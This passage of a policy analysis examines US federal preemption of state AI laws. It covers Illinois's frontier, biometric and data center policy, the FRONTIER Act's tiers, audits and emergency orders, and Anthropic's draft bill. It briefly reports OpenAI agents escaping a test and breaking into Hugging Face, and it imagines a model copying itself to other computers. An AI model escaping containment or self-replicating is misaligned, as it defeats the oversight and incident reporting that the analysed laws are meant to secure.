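Republicans in state legislatures are less hostile. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* treats the nearly unanimous vote for the frontier bill in Illinois as a sign that members of Trump's party will work with Democrats on AI. But that vote was on a state bill, and Republicans in Washington may vote differently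 on a federal one.

The day after Pritzker released his agenda, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, separately called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The group hoped Democrats would pay more attention to consumer protection and to people's access to the benefits of technology. It had also called the Illinois audit requirement premature, so it may want considerably weaker standards than Pritzker does.

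A coalition of groups wanted Congress to work in the opposite order from Pritzker, preempting some state laws before the federal rules were in place. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), sent in January, supported temporary preemption of certain state AI laws "while a durable national framework is developed".

That order gives companies immediate relief but weakens the pressure on Congress to write the framework. The industry has a strong reason to want a national framework while state laws remain in force. Once a moratorium suspends those laws, companies that dislike regulation can wait and ask for an extension. An expiry date would eventually restore the pressure, but a few years is a long time in AI development.

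### Do state AI laws conflict?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published a survey of the year's state AI legislation on 1 December. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had considered AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Megan Stokes, the CCIA's state policy director, who had already complained of conflicting state laws, said in a statement that "broad and inconsistent" laws could create needless compliance work and legal uncertainty. She wants a consistent national approach and targeted safeguards that hold "appropriate actors" responsible for harmful conduct.

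The number of bills is a poor measure of the problem because most bills fail. CCIA's own count for 2025 was 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Many of the 131 also cover unrelated subjects, such as AI in therapy and fake images of performers, and so cannot conflict with one another.

Chatbots are a better test, since many states regulate them at once. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. By September, 12 states had passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with a user. Three of the laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws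 Demand of AI Providers*, found that legislators in all 12 states wanted chatbots to disclose that they are AI, protect minors, respond properly to users in crisis and not pose as licensed professionals. But the laws differed significantly in which products they cover and what a provider must do.

Differences like these do not always create conflicts. Suppose one state requires a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is not human, and another requires a reminder every hour. A company can obey both by reminding everyone hourly. But if one state requires companies to keep conversations with minors for a year, in case of an investigation, and another requires them to delete those conversations after 30 days, no single policy satisfies both. The company then has to find out where each user lives and apply that state's rule.

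The first kind of difference still costs money, because lawyers must read every statute and the strictest one sets the rule for the whole country. A federal floor would reduce that cost if it were high enough that few states wanted to exceed it. It would not resolve the second kind, so Congress would need to choose one rule on storing conversations and override the others, but it could preserve stricter state laws on everything else.

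Stokes therefore has a reasonable case on chatbots, and it will get stronger in 2027 when the nine new laws take effect. Her case is weaker on frontier models because the three state laws are so similar.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA also argues that preemption would help the federal budget. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA published the paper while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws in the defense bill. The estimate is based on a 10-year pause on state and local AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025).

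Only a small part of Wagener's $600 billion estimate is a saving in the usual sense. He expects the government to spend $39 billion less on goods and services, according to CFO Dive. The other $561 billion, about 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains.

The government would collect that revenue only if state laws are discouraging businesses from using AI, the pause leads those businesses to adopt it, they become more productive as a result, and the economy grows enough to yield the extra tax. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies a little over $3 trillion in extra output over the decade, or slightly less than 1 percent of everything the country will produce.

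Wagener credits the gain to the removal of state laws. Few economists would be surprised if AI itself produced a gain of that size, but businesses have been adopting AI quickly with those laws in place. The estimate therefore depends on how much faster they would have adopted it without them. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA bases this on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, with no independent estimate to support it.

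The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If preemption raised adoption only enough to produce half the extra tax revenue, the total would fall to about $320 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, the government would save $39 billion, or $3.9 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of federal spending.

Another CCIA estimate shows the same sensitivity. In it, Wagener puts the ten-year benefit of preemption at up to $269 billion, made up of $65 billion in procurement savings and as much as $204 billion in tax. The $600 billion estimate has a tax figure nearly three times as large and a procurement figure 40 percent smaller. Two estimates by the same economist for the same organization should not differ this much if the method is reliable.

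Wagener compares state regulation with a pause on it, so the $600 billion figure, even if it were right, would not measure the cost of Pritzker's condition. Pritzker wants new federal duties, which would cost companies something whether or not Congress also preserved state law. The Illinois frontier act also contributes little to the supposed loss, because it regulates a few developers and does not stop any business from using their models. The state's hiring and therapy laws are more likely to slow adoption, but they are meant to prevent discrimination and bad treatment, and a budget estimate of this kind leaves out those benefits.

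A more useful figure would be how much companies spend complying with state AI laws that differ from one another, since a single national standard could remove only that part of their costs. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, so it is in a good position to ask them for that figure.

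## The agenda's privacy and data center proposals

Besides AI safety rules, Pritzker asked Congress for "durable" federal privacy laws and a requirement that data centers use energy and water efficiently. As with AI, he wants federal action on both to leave state laws in place. That would preserve Illinois's privacy law, one of the toughest in the country. The state has much less data center law to preserve because its legislature failed to agree on a bill in 2026.

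### What a federal privacy law would add

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records at hospitals, customer records at banks and information that websites collect from children under 13. These laws often don't cover fitness apps or data brokers (companies that buy and sell personal information). About 20 states had general consumer privacy laws by the end of 2025, but Illinois did not.

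National privacy bills would usually let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. Stricter bills would also stop a company from collecting more data than its service needs. That limit could greatly affect AI developers, who train models on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people.

"Durable" probably means a statute, since agency rules are easier to undo. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission required internet providers to get customers' consent before selling their browsing histories. Congress repealed the requirement the next year, before it took effect.

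### Why earlier bills failed

In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and given people a limited right to sue. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it would weaken California's protections, and the full House never voted on it. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought its enforcement was too weak.

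Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a House Republican, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which had a stronger right to sue. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the committee canceled its vote that June.

Business groups will generally accept federal duties if federal law replaces differing state laws, and they want only public officials to enforce those duties. Consumer advocates want stricter state laws to remain in force and people to be able to sue.

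House Republicans formed a working group in February 2025 to write another privacy bill, but Congress has not enacted one. Any bill still pending expires with the outgoing Congress on 3 January. Democrats can then write a bill with a right to sue, but they would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

### The Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois has regulated biometric data since 2008 under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get a signed release. The company may not sell the data. It must delete the data once it has served its purpose or three years after the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

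Individuals can sue companies that violate the act. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if those are larger. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The fixed sums are useful because the harm from a stolen fingerprint is hard to value in money, and a person can't replace a fingerprint like a password.

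In the best-known case, Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 because it had made digital templates of their faces without their consent to suggest names for people in photos. A federal judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November, Facebook announced that it would shut down the feature and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

The damages could also be enormous. In 2023 the state supreme court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate violation. Suppose a company never got written consent from 100 workers who clock in and out by fingerprint, four scans a day, 250 days a year. After two years each worker has given 2,000 scans. At $1,000 per scan, the company would owe $2 million per worker, or $200 million in all. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The judges noted that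 courts could award less and suggested that the legislature revisit the question.

Pritzker signed the resulting amendment in August 2024. Repeated collection from one person by the same method now counts as a single violation, so the company in the example would owe $100,000. The amendment also lets people sign the release electronically.

A federal ceiling could keep the consent rule and still remove most of the act's force. If Congress required consent but left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, the 100 workers could not sue, and the company would pay nothing unless an official brought a case. Congress can avoid this. The 2022 bill exempted the Illinois act by name, and the 2024 bill would have overridden it but let people in Illinois claim the same damages.

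Texas provides the best argument for public enforcement. Only its attorney general can enforce its biometric law, and in 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the state for $1.4 billion over the same photo feature, more than twice what Illinois users won. But Texas didn't bring its first case under the 2009 law until 2022, seven years after the Illinois users sued. The money also went to the state, not to the people in the photos.

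The act also has opponents in the data center industry, whose representatives warned in February 2026 that Illinois would miss out on data centers unless it weakened the law, according to a Chicago Tribune story excerpted by Capitol Fax (2026). The act applies to companies that possess biometric data as well as those that collect them, so an operator storing face scans for a customer has some reason to worry. The act has been in force since 2008 and may have discouraged some projects, but it has not kept the industry away. Illinois already has 222 data centers, according to Axios' *Gov. Pritzker slows down data center development* (2026).

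### What an efficiency rule would do

Engineers usually measure a data center's energy efficiency by dividing all the electricity it uses by the electricity its computers use. If the computers use 100 megawatts and the cooling and other equipment use 40, the ratio is 1.4. Better cooling might cut the 40 megawatts to 20, lowering the ratio to 1.2 and total use from 140 megawatts to 120.

Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool computers and uses little electricity, so a rule on energy alone could lead operators to use more water. Congress would have to set energy and water standards together.

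A data center's efficiency also has little to do with its size or with who pays. A center with 500 megawatts of computers and a ratio of 1.2 uses 600 megawatts, more than four times as much as the wasteful one above. It would pass an efficiency test but could still raise its neighbors' bills. Pritzker's request to Congress, at least as WTTW News summarizes it, is much narrower than what he wants in Illinois.

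The data center proposal also risks preempting state law. Federal law sets efficiency standards for refrigerators and many other products, and it generally bars states from setting their own. If Congress treated data centers the same way, Illinois could not impose stricter standards.

### The tax breaks and the pause

Pritzker used to encourage data center construction. In 2019 he called data centers "as critical a part of our infrastructure as our roads, trains and schools" and signed a law that exempts qualifying projects from sales taxes on their equipment. To qualify, a company must invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 permanent jobs.

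A 2024 state report found that 27 data centers had received incentives worth $983 million, an average of about $36 million each. At that average, incentives for a project that created only the minimum number of permanent jobs would be worth $1.8 million per job. Capitol News Illinois has described the $983 million as the estimated lifetime value of the tax breaks in one story and as their benefit from 2020 to 2024 in another, so the yearly cost is unclear.

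In his February budget plan, Pritzker proposed suspending the state tax incentives for two years, according to *Pritzker Announces Two Year Suspension of State Tax Incentives*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. He also asked legislators to raise data centers' electricity rates, according to Fortune (2026). Some legislators agreed about the tax breaks, and in a letter quoted by the Daily Herald they called it "unconscionable" to keep giving millions to large technology companies. The legislative session ended on 1 June without a law.

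Four days later, Pritzker told the state's commerce department to stop processing new incentive agreements from 1 July, though Illinois will honor existing ones. His press release, reprinted in Miller (2026), *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*, also set out a seven-point framework for a state law.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members wire data centers, objected at once. It argued that the centers bring billions of dollars in investment, thousands of construction jobs, permanent maintenance work and a larger local tax base. The union also wrote that "no governor — Democrat or Republican — is a king," and argued that the governor had no right to freeze a program that the legislature had created and never repealed.

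The projects do create jobs, but most end when construction does. Whether the tax breaks are worth it depends on how many projects would have gone to another state without them. If a company would have built in Illinois anyway, the state gave up tax revenue and gained nothing from the break. The union's complaint about method is harder to dismiss. Illinois Democrats made a similar complaint in December 2025, when Trump threatened to withhold broadband money that Congress had set aside for the states.

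### How data centers raise household bills

Northern Illinois is part of PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states. PJM pays power plants a price set by auction to be available when demand peaks. Utilities and other suppliers pass the cost on to customers. When PJM expects demand to grow faster than supply, the price rises for everyone.

The capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 for the year that began in June 2025. For a household that needs two kilowatts at the peak, that raises the annual capacity cost from roughly $21 to $197, even if the household uses no more electricity.

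Data centers are a major cause of rising electricity costs, but plants have also closed and new ones have been slow to connect. Pritzker's office estimates that data center demand has already added $13 billion to costs across PJM and could add another $37 billion in Illinois alone "in coming years". The second figure is hard to interpret because it is nearly three times the first, though it covers one state instead of 13, and the press release specifies no period for it. *Pritzker doubles down on clean-energy expansion*, from the Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the rise in Illinois electricity costs from all causes at about 15 percent from 2024 to 2025.

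Data centers can also raise household bills when utilities build equipment for them. If a utility spends $100 million on new lines and a substation for one data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, they pay for equipment that few of them use, and they keep paying if the center closes early. Pritzker wants Illinois to put data centers in a separate rate class and charge that class for the costs it causes. He also wants utilities to be able to cut power to data centers when the grid is under strain, depending on how much of their own clean energy the centers provide.

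### Water

A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, about as much as a medium-sized town, according to Pritzker's framework. Illinois does not know how much its 222 centers use, because they are not required to report it to the state.

Many data center operators say they use little or no water. Capitol Fax (2026) reported in May that Helena Volzer, a water policy specialist at the Alliance for the Great Lakes, thinks that is "very much not true". She wants to count the water used over a facility's whole operation, whatever its cooling system. A closed-loop system recirculates water inside the building, but the power plant that supplies its electricity may use a lot of water.

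Pritzker told reporters in June that Illinois has about 20 percent of the world's fresh water on its shores, in its rivers or underground (Miller, 2026, *Today's quotable*). All five Great Lakes together hold roughly that share of the world's surface fresh water, and Illinois borders one of them. A US Supreme Court decree also limits the state to taking about 2 billion gallons a day from Lake Michigan. One large data center would use about a quarter of 1 percent of that. The danger is mainly in places that depend on a shrinking aquifer, and a statewide average would hide it.

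### The bill that stalled

Environmental groups put their demands into the POWER Act (Senate Bill 4016 and House Bill 5513). It would stop utilities from shifting data centers' costs to other customers and require the centers to plan for new clean energy to power their operations. During peak demand, a center could draw power only in proportion to the clean energy it had added to the grid. The bill would also ban nondisclosure agreements between data centers and local governments, according to Beecher Local's *Questions loom after data center legislation stalls* (2026). The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition (2026), which introduced the proposal, complains of "back-room development deals" that leave residents out.

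In mid-October, Pritzker still expected a bill to be ready for the fall veto session (Talamonti, 2026, *Disagreement remains over data center legislation*), but talks broke down. Senator Ram Villivalam, a sponsor of the POWER Act, also had a narrower bill that environmental advocates called "skinny" (Doughterty, 2026, *Data center inaction*), and neither bill passed.

Miller (2026), in *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation*, blames the lack of data center regulation on the way Illinois makes energy law. Democratic leaders want unions and environmentalists to agree before a bill moves. Unions supply campaign money and workers, while environmentalists have public opinion on their side. At times in the fall, the two groups seemed further apart than ever. In the same session, large majorities of legislators voted for a bill to help the Chicago Bears build a stadium.

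The POWER Act's last chance is the early January session, before new legislators take office, according to Gopal (2026) in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*. A bill passed in January needs only a simple majority to take effect before June, while one passed in the veto session needs a three-fifths majority.

Pritzker is asking Congress to build on state leadership in a field where Illinois currently has a paused tax break and no law. His condition would still protect any law Illinois passes later.

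### Which government decides

Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the federal government regulates wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution. States also have authority over land use, which Illinois mostly leaves to cities and counties.

| Decision | Who has the main say |
|---|---|
| PJM's market rules and charges for interstate transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
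| What an Illinois utility charges to deliver power | Illinois Commerce Commission |
| Zoning for a data center | City or county |
| Air permits for backup generators | Illinois Environmental Protection Agency, under the federal Clean Air Act |
| State tax incentives | Illinois legislature and commerce department |

This division explains why Pritzker's framework would charge data centers for distribution, generation and transmission "where possible". Illinois can control distribution charges fairly easily. But a new data center in Virginia, which is also in PJM, can raise power prices in Chicago, and no Illinois law can prevent that. Pritzker has joined other governors in pressing PJM to make data centers cover their costs. Allocating these costs is a better subject for federal action than efficiency and would have made a stronger request to Congress.

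The boundary between federal and state authority may also change. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take authority over how large users connect to the interstate transmission network, a matter states have generally handled. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, by contrast, urges Congress to leave permitting to state and local governments and to stop presidents from using emergency powers to override zoning laws.

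### Data centers in Congress

Trump has mostly tried to speed up data center construction. An order he signed in July 2025 offers loans, grants and tax incentives to projects that include data centers needing more than 100 megawatts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). But he has also responded to anger over electricity bills. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), he called on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need, which is close to Pritzker's demand that they bring their own power. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Rate Payer Protection Pledge Is a Pragmatic Path Forward* (2026) welcomed the idea as a way to protect households without slowing construction.

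The House then passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by a wide margin. The bill would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Regulators could still reject the idea, so the bill would not set a minimum requirement. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked the bill in September because he thought it did not go far enough, and he offered an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Senate Democrats dismissed the House bill as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

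Two other proposals are much stricter. One Senate bill would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones 10 years to leave it, according to E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt all construction until Congress deals with the economic, environmental and safety effects, News From The States reported. A more modest measure in Congress would have federal agencies collect data on energy and water use and publish five-year projections. This is closest to Pritzker's request, since regulators can hardly set a sensible water standard without knowing how much water data centers use.

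### Tying data centers to AI safety

Pritzker's AI Cabinet is to study a bolder use of state power, tying data centers' tax incentives or permits to what the press release that Miller reprinted calls "safety, accountability, and transparency standards". The state might, for example, deny a tax break to a data center unless every AI developer using it had passed an outside audit.

A condition on a tax break is easier to defend in court than a condition on a permit, because companies don't have to apply for the tax break. But Pritzker has paused new incentives, so there are currently none to attach a condition to. A permit condition would be stronger, since a company cannot build without the permit. It would also look more like regulation of AI, and the environmental officials who issue generator permits would probably need a new law before they could ask about model safety.

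Either condition could fail to affect the AI developers it targets. The company that owns a data center often rents space to many customers and has no say in how they test their models. A developer can also train a model in Texas and serve Illinois customers from Indiana without a noticeable delay. Illinois has some leverage because it produces more nuclear power than any other state, which attracts companies that want a steady supply of carbon-free electricity. If the state asked for too much, the developers could go elsewhere, and the building trades would have a new reason to oppose the bill.

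## The bills in Congress and their chances, July to December 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, 17 days after Pritzker signed the Illinois act. Their bill is stricter than the Illinois act in several ways, but as introduced it would have overridden most of that act. On 19 November Trahan released a revision that would let stronger state laws stand. The change brought the bill close to what Pritzker wants from Congress and removed the feature the industry wanted most.

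### Who the bill covers

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as the state laws do, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later refinement. The copy on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26", which would be 260, but her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the sponsors mean 10²⁶.

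The bill then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. It calls the middle group "large frontier developers". The state laws use that name for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the table does not use it.

| Tier | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
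| Middle tier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Top tier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed body to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

A start-up that has spent $2 billion of investors' money on AI and earned $60 million in three years would need an audit under the federal bill. Illinois would not require one, because the company's annual revenue is far below $500 million. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $700 million on AI in three years must have an audit in Illinois and would not need one under the federal bill.

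A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. This official could raise the thresholds to keep the law from covering harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but could never lower them. That would be a problem if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### What developers would have to do

The federal bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as Illinois does, but the federal list of incidents is broader. Illinois requires a report on stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell the government in July that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

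The bill could also be tougher than Illinois on safety frameworks. Illinois lets each developer decide what to promise, while the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements. A company that chose an absurdly high threshold for danger could then be breaking federal rules even if it kept all its promises. The value of the requirements depends on who writes them. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and until January 2029 the secretary will work for Trump.

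The yearly federal audit would use the Illinois rules on auditors' independence and competence almost word for word, but it would cover less. The auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, while an Illinois auditor also checks the developer's transparency reports, its summaries of in-house risk and whether its statements are true.

Top-tier developers would face a stricter review by an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal license. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

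Under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk with any confidence, so the result would depend largely on the verifier's judgment. The definition also ignores who gets the benefits, so on a literal reading, a developer's large profits could justify a risk to people who never use its products.

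Licensing would partly solve the problem of lenient auditors. The developer would still pick and pay its verifier, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill weakens this incentive to be strict by making verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people or their families could sue only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

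The bill would fine a developer for refusing to hire a verifier or for hiding documents from one, but not for failing the verifier's test. Apparently, it also would not fine a developer for doing little in response to a damning report. For the worst cases, the bill provides for an emergency order.

### Fines and emergency orders

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A company 100 days late with its audit could owe $100 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

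The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the federal reports, so Illinois could enforce the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration that disliked the law could file a weak case and delay a stronger one from the state.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary would need to make a new finding to renew a final order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

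Illinois officials have no comparable power, and this is the part of the bill that best fits Pritzker's talk of nuclear weapons. It would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Section 9(b)

The July text would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which it named.

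The clause would have overridden most of what the Illinois act requires, namely frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports. It would probably have ended state registration too. The whistleblower section falls outside the three areas and would probably have survived.

Illinois would have kept nearly all its other AI laws. Section 9 preserves state laws that protect minors, govern a state's own purchases of AI, or regulate the use of AI. The last group should include the therapy and hiring laws. Strict liability for AI harm, which Pritzker's AI Cabinet is studying, also lies outside the three areas. Under the July text, Illinois could probably have made developers pay for disasters, but it would have lost the power to audit them.

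The word "new" could have led to a lawsuit. Illinois might have argued that its act was already law and so imposed nothing new. It would have struggled to win, because the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and Trahan's summary, which a judge might have consulted, lists the Illinois act among the targets.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates AI safety rules, objected to the clause in July. Its president, Brad Carson, was pleased that the sponsors had fixed some problems in the June draft. But he said preemption would begin at once, while the federal market for safety checks would take years to set up. He also said the clause might preempt laws protecting patients and consumers, and that it had no expiry date.

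If the bill had become law on 1 July 2027, the three states would have had to stop requiring incident reports that day, but the Under Secretary would have had until late December to set up a way to receive federal ones. Developers would have had until July 2028 to get their first federal audit, six months after the Illinois audits were due to start. The bill set no firm date for using verifiers, because top-tier developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first. The Commerce Department, which would run this system, had already missed its March 2026 deadline for listing the state AI laws it considered onerous.

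Carson's worry about patients comes from the loose wording of the clause on incident reporting, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophes. A state law requiring developers of diagnostic software to report errors that had hurt patients could have fallen under it.

The sponsors' June draft would have blocked state limits on AI development for three years, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. In the July bill, they accepted a much narrower block in exchange for making it permanent.

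### The revision of 19 November

In Trahan's new summary, Section 9(b) changes to floor preemption. State laws that protect people more than the federal act does would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. The outlet also reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet public.

There is no evidence that Pritzker's agenda prompted the change. The revision came 15 days after he published the agenda, but Trahan had been under pressure over preemption since June. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress demanding that the sponsors remove preemption. Legislators from Trahan's own state, Massachusetts, told her that a federal framework could gut consumer protections there, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). She had another reason after the midterms, because a bill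 that Democrats disliked was unlikely to pass a House they controlled.

The wording of the floor will strongly affect which state requirements survive. A federal 72-hour deadline is clearly more protective than California's 15 days, so developers would have to meet it. The audits are harder to compare, because the Illinois audit covers more documents but the federal system adds verifiers that Illinois lacks. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the federal act more protective and strike down the Illinois audit, but the audit would probably survive if the court compared the laws duty by duty. Congress could avoid the problem by preserving every state requirement that a company can meet while also obeying the federal act.

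The revised bill would satisfy Pritzker's condition if its floor were well drafted. It would also include the risk assessment, testing and monitoring he asked for in the agenda, and audits, which he did not mention.

### Obernolte, industry and the safety groups

Obernolte's position on the revision is less clear than Trahan's. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the July bill as a risk-based national framework, and he has argued since 2025 that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. A floor would let both do so. Obernolte may accept this to get a law passed, but Broadband Breakfast attributes the new summary to Trahan alone, so the bill's three Republican sponsors may not have agreed to it.

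The industry's trade groups lose the most from the change. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when the clause was still a ceiling. It has also been losing in the states. In May it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, saying it could fragment regulation, but Lamont signed it. A federal ceiling would let trade groups limit state laws through Congress instead of fighting them state by state. Under a floor, companies would have to meet new federal requirements and still follow Connecticut's and Illinois's laws.

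That is a fair complaint about paperwork, but a federal act would also bind rivals that sell no models in the three states.

The July bill had support among people who work on AI safety, despite its preemption clause. Charlie Bullock, whose doubts about Trump's executive order are discussed above, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Bullock still wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also supported the bill. Trahan welcomed the group's support, saying that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases.

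Bullock and Carson disagree less than it seems. Bullock was judging the requirements on developers, and the verifiers and emergency orders go well beyond any state law. Carson was asking what would protect the public before the federal system was ready. A federal floor would resolve most of Carson's objections, because state laws would stay in force in the meantime and an expiry date would matter much less.

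### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

This is because Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act in two ways. Evaluators would need no license under Anthropic's draft, so no official could stop a firm that was careless or friendly to the developer from doing evaluations. The government would also have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could order the model blocked first and defend the order afterward.

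An official who can shut down a company's main product could abuse that power, so requiring a court order is a useful check, especially on an administration that rewards its friends. But a court case takes time, and the government would often depend on the developer for its evidence. If a model is already copying itself to other computers, an order issued a week later may be useless. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order, followed by a hearing, seems the better compromise.

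The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this preemption clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had supported the Illinois act, so the clause looked like a reversal, but it could equally reflect a consistent preference for the same kind of rules at the national level. The rewritten clause will be better evidence of which explanation is right than the company's statements so far.

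### The Illinois audit under three bills

Two hypothetical companies illustrate how much the choice of bill matters. Both have trained frontier models, and Illinois will require each to hire an auditor from January 2028.

Bayline has $4 billion in annual revenue and has spent $9 billion on AI in three years. That puts it in the federal bill's middle tier, since the top tier requires $10 billion in spending. Corvane has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $700 million on AI, too little to require a federal audit. This example assumes each bill in turn becomes law on 1 July 2027.

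| Bill | Bayline | Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No Illinois audit; first federal audit due by July 2028 | No audit |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Illinois audit from January 2028; federal audit due by July 2028 | Illinois audit from January 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft | Depends on the rewritten clause on state laws | Depends on the same clause |

Bayline loses little under the July text. Its first audit comes as much as six months later and covers fewer documents, but the fines for skipping it are far higher. The Illinois attorney general could still receive the redacted report and sue under the federal law.

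The main problem with the July text is that it would bar Illinois from auditing any AI developer for catastrophic risk, including those the federal audit leaves out, such as Corvane. Corvane's models could be as capable as Bayline's, yet nobody outside the company would have to check whether it kept its safety promises.

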